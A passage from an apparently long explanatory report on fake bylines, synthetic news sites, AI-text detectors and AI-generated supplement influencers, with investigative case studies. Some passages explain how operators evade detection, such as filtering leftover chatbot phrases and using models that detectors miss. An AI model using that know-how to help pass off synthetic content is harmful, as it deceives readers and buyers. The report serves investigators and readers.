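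Blanchard replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and that public records requests, former trainees and a retired miner had helped piece the story together. This made the lack of evidence part of the story's appeal. Furedi then asked to see the records requests. A real request would have a date and an agency that could confirm receiving it. Blanchard ignored the question but quoted a fee of £500 and proposed spending five to seven days in the town, which does not exist. On 15 August Furedi accused Blanchard of publishing fabricated stories and got no reply.

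Furedi alerted Press Gazette, which searched for the people in Blanchard's published articles. It found no trace of Jessica Hu, supposedly a Chicago officiant known for online weddings, or of Rafa Gomez, supposedly a co-founder of a Toronto clothing label. The closest match for Kayla Reed, supposedly a Disneyland content creator with more than 100,000 followers, was a woman with 230 followers who had once posted about taking her children to the park. A hurried fact-checker can see a real name and a Disneyland picture in a partial match like this and stop looking.

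Press Gazette raised its doubts with Business Insider on 19 August, and Business Insider removed both essays within two and a half hours. Press Gazette published its findings on 21 August, about four months after the first articles appeared. All six publications eventually removed Blanchard's work.

Other editors then described their own encounters with Blanchard. One had rejected a vague pitch and made up an example to explain what the magazine wanted. Blanchard wrote back with a reporting plan that included an interview with the made-up example. Another had asked for previous work and received two scholarly papers with Blanchard's name on the first page. Later pages had a different surname at the top, and a search for the titles led to the real authors.

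### The articles and their author

The evidence of fabrication is very strong. Blanchard pitched a story about a town that doesn't exist, claimed other people's papers as previous work, and repeatedly quoted people nobody could find. A few untraceable sources might be private people, but several were supposed to be well known or to run businesses.

The evidence that AI wrote the articles is weaker. Several editors thought the pitches sounded like a chatbot, and Index on Censorship concluded that its article "appears to have been written by AI". Wired reached the same view, although two detector results suggested otherwise. But journalists invented sources long before chatbots existed, so an invented source isn't proof that AI wrote an article.

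Press Gazette found no journalist called Margaux Blanchard on LinkedIn or elsewhere online, and Blanchard didn't respond when asked for evidence of being one. Blanchard's career as a journalist is therefore almost certainly fictional. But somebody answered the emails and took the money, since Index on Censorship and Naked Politics both confirmed that they had paid. Andrew Frelon, the Velvet Sundown's false spokesman, later posed as Blanchard on X and claimed to have run the scheme, but he tagged his account of it "satire" and "fiction", and the operator's identity remains unconfirmed.

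In a similar case, Steve Dinneen, the editor of City AM Magazine, did find the person behind the name. He had received a pitch about fried chicken shops in London from a supposedly American writer called Joseph Wales. It mentioned a branch of a restaurant chain that did not exist. According to Press Gazette, Dinneen traced the writer to Nairobi and interviewed him by video call. The writer was Wilson Kaharua, a former copywriter who paid for alerts about editors' requests and answered them with pitches from the chatbot DeepSeek. Kaharua said he would have researched the article online and with help from relatives in London if Dinneen had accepted the pitch.

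Kaharua also got around payment checks. Some clients paid him in cryptocurrency. With others, he used a fake driving licence bought on the dark web and a PayPal account in the name of Joseph Wales. He paid $3.99 a month for a US telephone number. Wired's payment check worked because the company insisted on more than PayPal, and a publication that accepted PayPal alone would have paid him without noticing the false identity.

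### Experts and crypto writers

Press Gazette has since found many more people who seem not to exist, most of them quoted experts. Public relations firms offer these experts to journalists by email, and a quotation can get a client a mention or a link. For *Faces of fakery*, Waugh and Ponsford (2026) took 50 articles from each of five British news brands, checked the experts quoted in them, and found more who were probably fake. They picked those brands because each had quoted such experts before, so the results can't show how common the problem is across the press.

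Mediaweek's *Inside the media's fake expert problem* reports that Press Gazette also compiled a list of 50 apparently nonexistent experts who had featured more than 1,000 times in British media. The list excludes real people who exaggerated their qualifications. Some of the listed names were linked to an essay-writing service that admitted its writers use fake names and stock photographs. People may therefore have written some of the quotations, in which case those experts would be invented but not necessarily AI personas.

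*Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, September 2026) exposed a widely quoted psychology expert who was also the "expert in residence" of an art materials website. A therapist should have qualifications that a training institution can confirm, but a journalist who needs one sentence before a deadline is unlikely to ask for them, especially when Forbes has already quoted the same person. Blanchard gained credibility in the same way, by sending editors links to earlier articles.

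*Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake* (Dupré, 2026) describes Press Gazette's investigation of another group, four freelancers who had promoted particular cryptocurrencies in well-known outlets. According to PPC Land's *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist*, the four had published more than 1,000 articles, and three months later none had come forward to prove they existed. Their silence has become an important part of the evidence against them. On 3 September, *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) questioned whether four more journalists were real. Hacker Noon and Information Age took articles down.

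A working journalist who read such an accusation could answer it with one call to an editor, and would have good reason to, so months of silence are suspicious. But a real person who took money to promote a coin under a pen name would also stay quiet, so these eight writers are unverified but haven't been proven to be AI personas.

### When the person is real

Ben Touati, a real journalist, left Esports Insider in March 2026. *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer’s byline* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that months later, 28 casino articles appeared under his name on the site's German-language pages. Touati says he did not write them, and Press Gazette found that they were AI-generated. A reader who looked him up would have found a real person with a career in the field and would probably have trusted the articles. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over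 their byline* (Waugh, 2026) had reported a similar case in July. To catch this kind of deception, an investigator has to ask the person whether they wrote the article.

The opposite mistake is to call real people AI. In March 2026 an X account named the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute falsely accused The New York Times of publishing a "fabricated" photograph of a crowd in Tehran. Silverman and Mantzarlis explain that the account ran screenshots of an Instagram post through forensic software. One of the software's tests, error level analysis, looks for parts of an image that respond differently to compression, which can be a sign of editing. Instagram had already compressed the photograph, and the screenshots included parts of the app, so the results were worthless. The first post in the thread drew more than 600,000 views before the account deleted its claims.

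The newspaper could defend its picture because it had the original and a large audience. A private person would find this harder. Suppose Ruth Tolley, the retired ferry captain in the earlier example, really did captain ferries, but under her maiden name and for a company that closed decades ago. A reporter who searched for Captain Tolley would find nothing. Tolley could settle the matter with an old payslip or a former shipmate's phone number, but only if the reporter asked her before publishing.

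### Personas that claim very little

Investigators had less to check about Emily Hart than about Foster. The account presented her as a 23-year-old nurse from Buffalo who lived in New York City and loved ice fishing, and it posted in support of Trump. According to KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, a 22-year-old medical student in India, who uses the pseudonym Sam, created her with Google's Gemini in January 2026. Sam had seen an AI-generated "blonde military girl", possibly Foster, posing with Trump and wanted to copy the account's success.

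Emily Hart's claim to be a nurse was much less specific than a claim to be a soldier who meets presidents. A reporter could search for nurses with that name, but it is common enough that the search might turn up several real ones. One video mentioned a shift at Bellevue, a New York hospital, which a reporter could have called. Sam also hid the errors that exposed other personas. Gemini generated eyes and hair poorly, so Emily wore sunglasses and a red "Make America Great Again" cap, even indoors.

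Sam once accidentally set the location on Emily's Facebook profile to New Delhi. A man who messaged her noticed but concluded that she had travelled to India and warned her that it was unsafe for women.

Ej Dickson, who investigated the account for Wired, became suspicious because it seemed unlikely that such an outspoken conservative would choose to study and live in New York City. KQED's host wondered who goes ice fishing in a bikini. These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but many real people have unlikely biographies. Dickson got solid evidence by finding Sam, who explained how he had created the persona.

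Opinion pieces and personal essays are similarly hard to check, because they need no sources. In May 2023 The Irish Times published an article by Adriana Acosta-Cortez, supposedly a 29-year-old Ecuadorian health worker in Dublin, attacking the use of fake tan. Index on Censorship's *Will artificial intelligence be the death of journalism?* (2025) reports that she did not exist and that the newspaper said four days later that AI may have helped to produce the text and the photograph. Furedi said of Blanchard that a writer could get away with a made-up opinion article but not with a made-up place.

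Blanchard's essays for Business Insider support this. They were about the author's own life and stayed online for four months, until Press Gazette connected them with articles that named other people. Business Insider later removed more first-person essays by other authors because it doubted that they were true. An operator who has learned from these cases can leave out the Army, the mining town and the quoted experts, and instead invent a fitness model with only a first name who lives in a city of eight million, so that a reporter has nobody to call.

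## Synthetic news sites: from leftover chatbot phrases to text detectors

A synthetic news site looks like an ordinary news outlet, but AI writes most or all of its articles. It gives investigators more to check than an AI fitness model with only a first name, because it has to keep publishing, often dozens of articles a day, and they can test every one.

In April 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, looked for news sites written by AI. Its analysts used several search engines and a media monitoring service to find phrases that chatbots often produce, according to Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned*. They then used text classification to check that AI had written most or all of each site, and found 49 such sites in seven languages.

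A leftover chatbot phrase is a refusal or other stock text, such as "as an AI language model", that an operator publishes by mistake. It is strong evidence that a chatbot wrote the article, because human writers rarely use such phrases except when quoting a chatbot. It also suggests that nobody read the article before it was published. Investigators have caught social media accounts in the same way. But the method finds only careless operators. A simple filter that deletes any sentence containing "language model" would hide a site from this search, even if AI still wrote all of its articles.

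Within weeks NewsGuard raised its count to 125, as MediaPost reported, and The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* later gave the figure as 966. By March 2026 the count had reached 3,006, but NewsGuard had changed its method. Software from Pangram Labs now scans whole sites for AI-written text, and NewsGuard's analysts review the results. This method can find sites that never published a chatbot phrase, so some of the increase must come from the change in method, and the counts from 2023 and 2026 do not accurately measure growth.

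### What puts a site on the list

NewsGuard calls these sites "AI Content Farms". In its announcement of the new system on 12 March, NewsGuard (2026) gave three conditions for listing one:

1. Pangram's detector finds that AI produced a substantial portion of the content.
2. The site does not clearly disclose this.
3. An average reader would assume that human writers or journalists produced the content.

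*Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, the company's public tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, adds a fourth condition: strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. Leftover chatbot phrases are now mainly an example of this evidence. If an editor corrects every AI-written article but never tells readers about the AI, the site meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. A detector can't determine whether there was human oversight, because it analyzes only the finished text. The EU's rule on AI-written news text also exempts articles that a person has reviewed and takes responsibility for.

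In March NewsGuard said the list had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. The latest count, on a page of NewsGuard reports that runs to August 2026, is 3,749. The list grew by only 743 sites, though the announced pace would have added well over 1,000. Growth may have slowed, or NewsGuard may be slow to update the public number.

Either way, the list covers only part of the problem. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) describes the work of the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach, who has identified more than 15,000 such sites in French alone. Manach began in early 2024, when Google Alerts kept sending him to unfamiliar news sites whose journalists turned out not to exist. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites he has found, so they must run dozens each on average.

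Most of these sites make their money from automated advertising, which places ads with little regard for the page's content. In October 2025 a site called "News 24" falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to end its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer. Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl, but the story carried ads for Expedia, AT&T and other large brands. Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* that monthly requests for ads from AI-made pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. Other operators want influence, and NewsGuard has linked 358 of the sites on its March list to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers.

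### How a text detector works

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model can estimate the probability of each word from the words before it, and AI-written text tends to consist of words that such a model finds likely. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) includes a detector of this kind, which averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

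**score = (1/n) × [log p(word 1) + log p(word 2, given word 1) + … + log p(word n, given all earlier words)]**

A higher score suggests AI. The obvious trouble is that people also write predictable prose, such as weather reports and football results.

Pangram and its competitor GPTZero instead train neural networks on examples of human and AI text. Pangram's developers take a human text and prompt a language model to write a closely matching text, called a "mirror". A mirror of a restaurant review is another restaurant review, so the network can't use the subject to tell them apart, as with the synthetic versions of real songs that Deezer's researchers made. The developers also look for human texts that the network wrongly marks as AI, and add these, with their mirrors, to the next round of training.

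*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, which used an earlier version of Pangram, explains that the software divides an article into segments, gives each a probability of being AI-written, and then calculates an overall score and label. Newer versions have three main labels, roughly "AI", "human" and a middle category for mixed or AI-assisted text.

Detection software flags a text when its score passes a threshold that someone has to choose. Developers can run the detector on texts known to be written by people and choose a threshold that flags, say, 1% of them. With a stricter threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text.

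Good detectors can still disagree. The newspaper researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of them. They disagreed on 10 articles that Pangram had labelled as human and 108 that it had labelled as AI, and nobody knows which detector was right about those 108.

### Misses and false positives

Detectors do best on text written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini-3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither detector made a mistake. But 200 human texts are too few to show that false positives are very rare. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human writing would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 200 human texts.

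The choice of detector also matters. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors by overall accuracy. Pangram came first with 0.982 out of 1, followed by GPTZero with 0.909. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, detected AI text well but also flagged more human text as AI, so a positive result from it is less reliable.

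Rewritten text is much harder to detect. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models rewrite the abstracts of scientific papers published before ChatGPT existed. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points and wrote a new one from them, much as a synthetic news site might rewrite a rival's article. The researchers then tested Pangram on 400 rewrites from each model and 5,000 original abstracts.

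Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 5,000 originals, or 0.02%. The share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a recent Meta model. The test used abstracts rather than news articles, and Pangram has since retired the tested version. Even so, an operator who happened to use Muse-Glimmer would have been much more likely to avoid detection than one who used GPT-5.

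Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, and the results help explain why a new model can be hard to detect. They trained each detector only on a company's earlier models and set it to flag 1% of human abstracts. For 18 of 20 newer models, the detectors still caught at least 85% of the rewrites. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, at 3.8%, the two models whose word choice differed most from their predecessors'. A detector that has worked well for years can therefore fail as soon as a company releases a new model.

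Retraining helps, since a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 97.4% of them. To cover all 23 models, the researchers ran 23 specialised detectors side by side and flagged any abstract that set off at least one. This caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

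The middle label, "mixed", causes many of the false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors very rarely labelled these essays "AI", but the false positive rate rose sharply when the researchers also counted "mixed" as a sign of AI use. For GPTZero, it rose about tenfold when they also accepted low-confidence verdicts. Similarly, a scan of news sites that counts only the "AI" label misses operators who lightly edit AI text, but one that also counts "mixed" wrongly flags real newspapers.

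General-purpose AI models can now detect AI-written text too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that the best ones match trained detectors and almost never label human writing as AI-generated, though false positives are more common on newer text. Some of these apparent errors may be correct, because nobody can be sure that a person wrote a recent article without AI help. This makes it very hard to measure false positives on news sites, where nearly everything worth testing is recent.

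### From one article to a whole site

Even a low false-positive rate causes problems when synthetic sites are rare. Suppose an investigator scans 100,000 news sites, 1,000 of which are synthetic, with a detector that catches 95% of the synthetic sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The detector would flag 950 synthetic sites and 990 others, so more than half of the flagged sites would be false positives.

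- It correctly flags 95% of 1,000 sites, which is 950.
- It wrongly flags 1% of 99,000 sites, which is 990.

Only 49% of the 1,940 flagged sites are synthetic, even though the detector wrongly flags just 1% of human sites, because human sites outnumber synthetic ones 99 to 1. If it wrongly flagged only 0.02% of human sites, as Pangram did with the abstracts, there would be about 20 false positives.

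Human review makes the first result usable. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each site would need over 16,000 hours to check all 100,000, but only about 320 hours to check the flagged ones. The analyst should look for evidence that the detector didn't use, since rereading the same article would mostly repeat what the detector did. NewsGuard's analysts look for a disclosure, human bylines and other contextual signs, according to Trend Hunter's *NewsGuard Partners With Pangram to Launch AI Content Farm Tool* (2026). But reviewing flagged sites won't find the 50 synthetic sites the detector missed.

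Testing many articles from each site helps with both kinds of error. The table assumes that the detector wrongly flags 1% of human articles and that its mistakes are independent. The last two columns compare a detector that catches 95% of AI articles with one that catches only 20%, roughly Pangram's rate on Muse-Glimmer.

| Rule for flagging a site | Human sites wrongly flagged, of 99,000 | Synthetic sites caught, of 1,000, at 95% per article | Synthetic sites caught, of 1,000, at 20% per article |
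|---|---|---|---|
| The one article tested is flagged | 990 | 950 | 200 |
| At least 5 of 20 articles are flagged | fewer than 1 | nearly all | 370 |
| At least 10 of 100 articles are flagged | fewer than 1 | nearly all | 998 |

With 100 articles, even the poor detector finds almost every synthetic site. The sites use AI to publish an enormous number of articles, which makes them easier to catch.

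Real results would be worse, because mistakes on one site are not independent. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research in which detectors flagged non-native English speakers more often, so a small paper with one such reporter might get dozens of false flags for the same reason. Genuine newspapers also use AI. If 9% of a newspaper's articles are partly AI-written, the average that the newspaper researchers found, it could easily reach 10 flags in 100 even if the detector made no mistakes. Raising the limit to 50 would protect the newspaper but would again miss the sites that use a hard-to-detect model. An analyst still has to look at who runs the site and what they tell readers.

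Cost is another limit. *Frontier models need only one text* puts Pangram's standard price at $376 per 1,000 documents, compared with $27 for Sol, a model from OpenAI. At those prices, testing 100 articles on each of 100,000 sites would cost about $3.8 million with Pangram and $270,000 with Sol. A large customer presumably pays less, but a local reporter can't afford to scan the web this way.

### A newspaper that came back

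Reporters usually start with a single site and investigate its staff and owner. The *Ashland Daily Tidings*, an Oregon newspaper founded in 1876, closed in 2023. Its website then reappeared with eight supposed contributors and regularly published stories that seemed to be AI rewrites of other publications' work. OPB (2024), Oregon's public broadcaster, discussed its investigation of the site on air on 10 December 2024.

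The Daily Astorian's *AI slop invades Oregon's local journalism* (2024) recounts how OPB's reporters searched social media for every listed contributor and contacted former employers. None of the eight was a reporter working in southern Oregon. Three journalists replied that they did not know the site was using their names or pictures. After OPB began contacting people, the site removed more than half of the staff from the page and put other bylines on their existing stories.

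Asking the real people named in the bylines was the decisive step, as it was with the casino articles under Ben Touati's name. Bert Etling, a former editor of the paper, had noticed the revived site soon after it appeared, but many readers would have seen only a familiar name.

People who know a place can often spot a false story faster than they can spot a fake reporter. On 25 June 2026, a site called The Editorial reported that a media start-up had put 47 weekly newspapers in Alabama out of business. BirminghamWatch's *Another phony story. But (surprise!) some people still trust the media* (2026) debunked the story on 9 July, by which time the article was offline. In British Columbia, *Inside a Surrey ‘local news’ site run by AI* (Vescera, 2026) found that Surrey Speak had published an AI-generated picture of a real murder victim and false information about a Vancouver politician.

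### Brown Brothers Media

Brown Brothers Media bought real publications and filled them with AI-written articles. Dupré and Christian investigated the company in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Futurism, 17 September 2026). They counted many thousands of articles a month across its network, and the company had boasted in 2025 of more than 50 million page views a month. Former insiders told them that the company fired a large share of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI.

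One of the publications was *Space Daily*, which had covered space for more than three decades. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, looked into two of its experts. Supposedly, "Dr. Katherine Chen" had spent fifteen years at NASA designing systems for deep space missions, and "Dr. James Whitfield" was a medical researcher at the European Space Agency. The European agency told Futurism it had no record of Whitfield ever working there. NASA declined to comment, but its website never mentioned a Katherine Chen.

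The company then admitted that before May 2026 its publications had used bylines "that did not identify real people", some with invented credentials, and said it had since stopped. This is better evidence than either agency's records, because it came from the operator and covered the whole network. But the admission was about the bylines, and the evidence that AI wrote the articles comes from Futurism's reporting.

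After the reporters' months-long investigation, *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Dupré, 2026) listed the sites they had linked to the company. A reader who doubted one expert at *Space Daily* could now learn that the same company owned *VegOut* and *Silicon Canals*. A detector would have had to flag each site separately, and wouldn't have shown that they shared an owner.

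Most readers seemed to come from Google, whose news service often put the network's articles at the very top. Google gave the reporters only a generic comment and took no lasting action that they could see. That appeared to change after the exposé was published. On 30 September, 13 days later, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing, at least temporarily.

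### The South Florida Standard

The South Florida Standard, which had no history to exploit, called itself an "independent, locally owned digital news publication", according to Dupré in *An Entire “Local Newspaper” Just Shut Down*. It presented its editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah, and published three stories a day, including weekends. The news organisation Florida Trib and the podcast Question Everything exposed the site in May 2026, a few months after its launch. WLRN also published the Trib's report as *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026).

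Delgado and the other reporters had almost no professional history outside the site. Their few social media profiles dated from early 2026 and had no posts or followers. This made the staff very doubtful about the reporters but gave no clue about who operated the site. The site's administrators answered questions by email without identifying themselves. They said AI had generated all the names at random and that they planned to sell the site to an investor.

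The reporters then asked Casey Frechette, a journalism professor with 20 years of web development experience, to examine the site's source code. Frechette found that the Standard shared its code with two other sites, the Charleston Sentinel and the San Francisco Download, and was "99% confident" that one operator managed all three. The code also contained links to The Discoverability Company, a Philadelphia firm that helps clients make unwelcome search results harder to find.

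The reporters' names were another clue. Across the three sites, the Trib found at least nine who shared a name with somebody accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. The firm's founder, Drew Chapin, had pleaded guilty to defrauding investors in 2021 and now advised people with convictions on burying old stories about themselves under newer pages. A search for a convicted person's name might bring up a harmless article by a "reporter" with the same name. The administrators called the matches coincidental, which is hard to believe because at some points in 2023 every reporter on the San Francisco Download's homepage shared a name with a convicted fraudster, including Chapin.

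Chapin acknowledged responsibility for the Standard and described it as a six-month experiment in how search engines rank pages. He would not confirm or deny that any of the people were clients. He showed a reporter that an AI assistant could create a local news site in 15 minutes, with staff, biographies and articles, from a short prompt and a $10 domain name.

Chapin said he had set up 17 such sites, which had drawn a little over 44,000 visitors in all, but he would not give the reporters a full list. The small audience may explain why the San Francisco Download, online since 2023, lasted more than two years before anyone exposed it. The administrators removed staff biographies from the Standard when the Trib began asking questions and later took the site down, but the Internet Archive had kept copies.

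## AI influencers who sell products: following the seller

The reporters who exposed the South Florida Standard found its operator through the website's code. An AI influencer on Instagram or TikTok has no website to inspect, but one that sells something must give its followers a way to pay. An investigator can therefore start by tracing where the product comes from and who receives the money, and examine the influencer's face later.

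Suppose that Ruth Tolley, the imaginary ferry captain, gives up sea ballads and starts recommending a seaweed capsule for stiff knees on TikTok. A reporter who wants to know who is behind her could take these steps:

1. Buy the capsules and read the label. American law requires a supplement's label to give the name and place of business of its manufacturer, packer or distributor.
2. Look up the seller on the shop page. In the United States, a business that takes at least $20,000 a year through an online marketplace generally has to give buyers its name and address.
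3. Search trademark and company registers for the brand, which can lead to its owners and their other brands.
4. Follow the link under the video. An affiliate link contains a code that the shop uses to pay a commission to whoever brought in the buyer. The shop knows who receives the money, but an outsider sees only the code.
5. Search for paid advertisements. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish a library of the ads they run, including who paid for them.

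The label, the shop page and the registers lead to the company that sells the capsules, but that company may not know about Tolley. Many brands pay a commission to anyone who signs up and makes a sale, so a student in another country could have invented the captain without asking the company. To connect the company to the persona, the reporter needs a script, a contract, a payment or an admission. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* mentions that the radio station LBC found links to a supplement brand, Wellness Nest, on deepfake videos of the late television doctor Michael Mosley. Such links identify the brand but don't show who made the videos.

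Advertising records can leave the same gap. In a partnership ad on Instagram or Facebook, a brand pays to show a creator's post to more people, and the creator gets a fee or a share of the sales. *Temu spent up to $962 million on ads* (Edwards, 2026) describes how Online Risk Labs, a Czech non-profit, studied the shopping site Temu using European ad records. In the first four months of 2026, 100 creators accounted for 74% of Temu's partnership ads in the EU and the UK. The researchers considered 73 of them probably fake, citing signs such as username changes. These signs are good reasons to doubt the accounts, but they don't show that AI made the people in them, so the 73 can't be counted as AI personas. Temu had clearly paid for the ads, but Edwards could not establish whether it was behind the accounts or had been fooled by scammers.

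### Melanskia

In March 2026 The New York Times reported that Melanskia, an Amish influencer with more than 300,000 Instagram followers, was AI-generated (reprinted in The Star as *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements*). The videos showed Melanskia milking cows, baking bread and visiting what looked like a Costco. The character urged followers to clear "industrial waste" from their livers with Modern Antidote, a drink mix that sold on Amazon for just under $50 a jar. The account did not disclose the use of AI.

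Some people had doubts. One Instagram user had thought the Amish weren't allowed electricity, and an Amazon reviewer called the product an "AI SCAM". But the decisive evidence came from Josemaria Silvestrini, the 28-year-old owner of Modern Antidote, who was running the company from Shanghai while finishing a master's degree. He spoke openly to the Times about his AI influencers and said he had also used AI to design the logo, packaging and website. The article doesn't explain how the reporters reached him, but the jar on Amazon was an obvious place to start.

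Unlike Andrew Frelon, the Velvet Sundown's false spokesman, Silvestrini had a clear connection to the persona, because he owned the product Melanskia was selling. He had little to gain from claiming a fake influencer that wasn't his.

Even so, the article names the seller, Silvestrini, but none of the more than three dozen independent creators who make the videos for him and post them from what look like personal accounts. Silvestrini told the Times that he knew of New York's coming law on synthetic performers in ads and was working with lawyers to comply.

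He also planned to run a clinical study, once he could afford one, to test his claim that the mix affects microplastics in the body. Exposing Melanskia doesn't settle whether the product works, but it discredits any personal testimonial from the character. An avatar cannot have used a product or felt its benefits, as a vice-president of the National Advertising Division, an American advertising self-regulator, said in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026).

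The Times found a similar account with 125,000 followers. It featured an AI-made Buddhist monk who spoke with an English accent and claimed to live in Tibet. A self-described "hustler" in Miami ran the account to promote fibre supplements and soursop bitters.

### Hundreds of doctors and healers

The newspaper returned to the subject in a video report on 21 July 2026. According to *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation* (McEvoy, 2026), the reporters had reviewed hundreds of social media ads in which AI-made doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoted supplements, apparently to older women in particular. *Your Wife Won’t Recognise You* (Kaur) describes one ad claiming that a supplement called Sculptique had helped people with stage 3 kidney disease more than medication did.

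The reporters repeatedly saw the same scenery, including American flags, pleasant suburbs and fake diplomas on office walls. They also interviewed a buyer, spoke to a Chinese advertising agency, and sent several examples to TikTok and Meta, which removed them.

Neither Kaur nor McEvoy reports how the Times chose the ads, how it confirmed that AI had made each face, or how many sellers were behind the ads. Flags and suburbs are weak evidence because ordinary advertisers use them too. The review shows that such ads are easy to find, but it can't show what share of supplement advertising they make up.

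The number of ads doesn't show how many operators there are either. With 40 employees and hundreds of accounts, the Chinese agency produced about 1,200 AI videos a day at about $10 each. It could have made every ad in the review in a day, though there is no evidence that it made any of them. Vivi Yi, who spoke to the reporters about the agency's work, would not show them any supplement ads because doing so would break a contract with the brands.

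A supplement ad has to name its product, so the Times could identify the brands, but anonymous limited liability companies (LLCs) ran many of those brands. Some American states let people form an LLC without putting their names on the public record, so a reporter who searches the register may find the company but not the names of the people who run it.

The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association for supplement makers, responded to the report by renewing its support for a mandatory product registry at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A registry could show which company is responsible for a product, but not who made the ads.

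### Rosabella

The Times interviewed Pamela Wundrow, a 71-year-old retired truck driver with an autoimmune disease. She had ordered moringa capsules from Rosabella after seeing ads on Facebook, and took them daily for months. In February 2026 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention linked the capsules to an outbreak of drug-resistant salmonella. Wundrow had no salmonella symptoms, but said her existing health problems had got worse.

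In its March article, the Times found that TikTok labelled some of Rosabella's AI videos but not others. Several unlabelled posts in Spanish featured naturopaths and nutritionists who had different faces but the same voice.

One of Rosabella's promoters taught a method that could easily produce this result. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes a YouTube tutorial by Harry Chang, a New Zealander who makes AI videos for commission. For a video about cleaning the liver, Chang copied another account's script and changed it to present the product as a traditional remedy from Africa or Asia. He generated two women with Google's Veo 3 and HeyGen, then chose one of the voices he had saved in the voice generator ElevenLabs under names such as "Latisha 1". The video got 1.3 million views. When a creator reuses a saved voice with a new face, attentive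 listeners can notice that the voice is the same.

Boasting also helped investigators find the people involved. When the podcast *Conspirituality* covered AI wellness influencers earlier in 2026, it wasn't clear who was behind them. Mallory DeMille, who studies the supplement industry, then searched YouTube and TikTok and found men making millions from the accounts, according to the podcast's *The AI Slop Machine is Worse Than You Think*.

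404 Media linked Rosabella to Luca Washenko through trademark filings that listed him as a co-founder. His LinkedIn profile described him as the founder of MNY Ventures, which used Rosabella's logo and was advertising for an editor to make "10 high-quality AI videos per day" from preset scripts. In one video, Washenko called himself a lead coach on Rosabella's server and said the brand had paid creators over $400,000 in the previous month. In another, he presented Chang with a Rolex on stage. That video disappeared from YouTube after 404 Media asked about it.

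Rosabella had told 404 Media that it did not use "any AI-generated accounts" to promote its products, but the job advertisement makes this hard to believe.

### Humann's lawsuit

In February 2026 Humann, which sells a competing beetroot product called SuperBeets, sued Rosabella's parent company, Ambrosia Brands. Humann alleges that Ambrosia directed and influenced hundreds of TikTok Shop videos and ads. Its main evidence of how this worked is a private channel on the chat service Discord, where Humann says Ambrosia coached creators in making AI-generated ads. The creators earned a commission whenever a viewer bought Rosabella products through their links.

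Humann also argues that all or nearly all the doctors in the posts it cites are fictitious and AI-generated. One of them, a man in a white coat, appeared on the account "poormaninla" on 14 June 2025, eight months before the suit.

TikTok viewers could see the doctor and the shop link but not the Discord channel. To an outsider, a hundred accounts promoting the same powder with similar scripts might be one company's campaign, or a hundred unconnected people copying what has recently sold well. Evidence of coaching would help to decide between these explanations, and the two companies disagree on this point. Ambrosia replied in court that Humann had alleged no facts showing that Ambrosia "induced or materially contributed" to what third parties did.

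The public evidence gives each side some support. A company that recruits editors to follow its scripts is plainly involved in AI advertising, and Washenko described himself as a coach. But Chang said he took his liver script from another account, so some of the material may have spread among creators without the company's instruction. Humann is also a competitor with an interest in the outcome.

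These are still allegations, and the strongest evidence may not have emerged yet. If the case goes ahead, it will reach discovery, when each side in an American lawsuit can demand documents and testimony from the other. Discovery could produce the full Discord messages, the instructions to video editors, and payment records that match TikTok accounts to the people who ran them. A reporter could not match the accounts to those people from the videos. If the judge dismisses the case or the companies settle, the public may never see this evidence. When 404 Media described the suit in mid-2026, it reported no ruling and thought it unclear whether a competitor could win such a case.

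### Agreements not to talk

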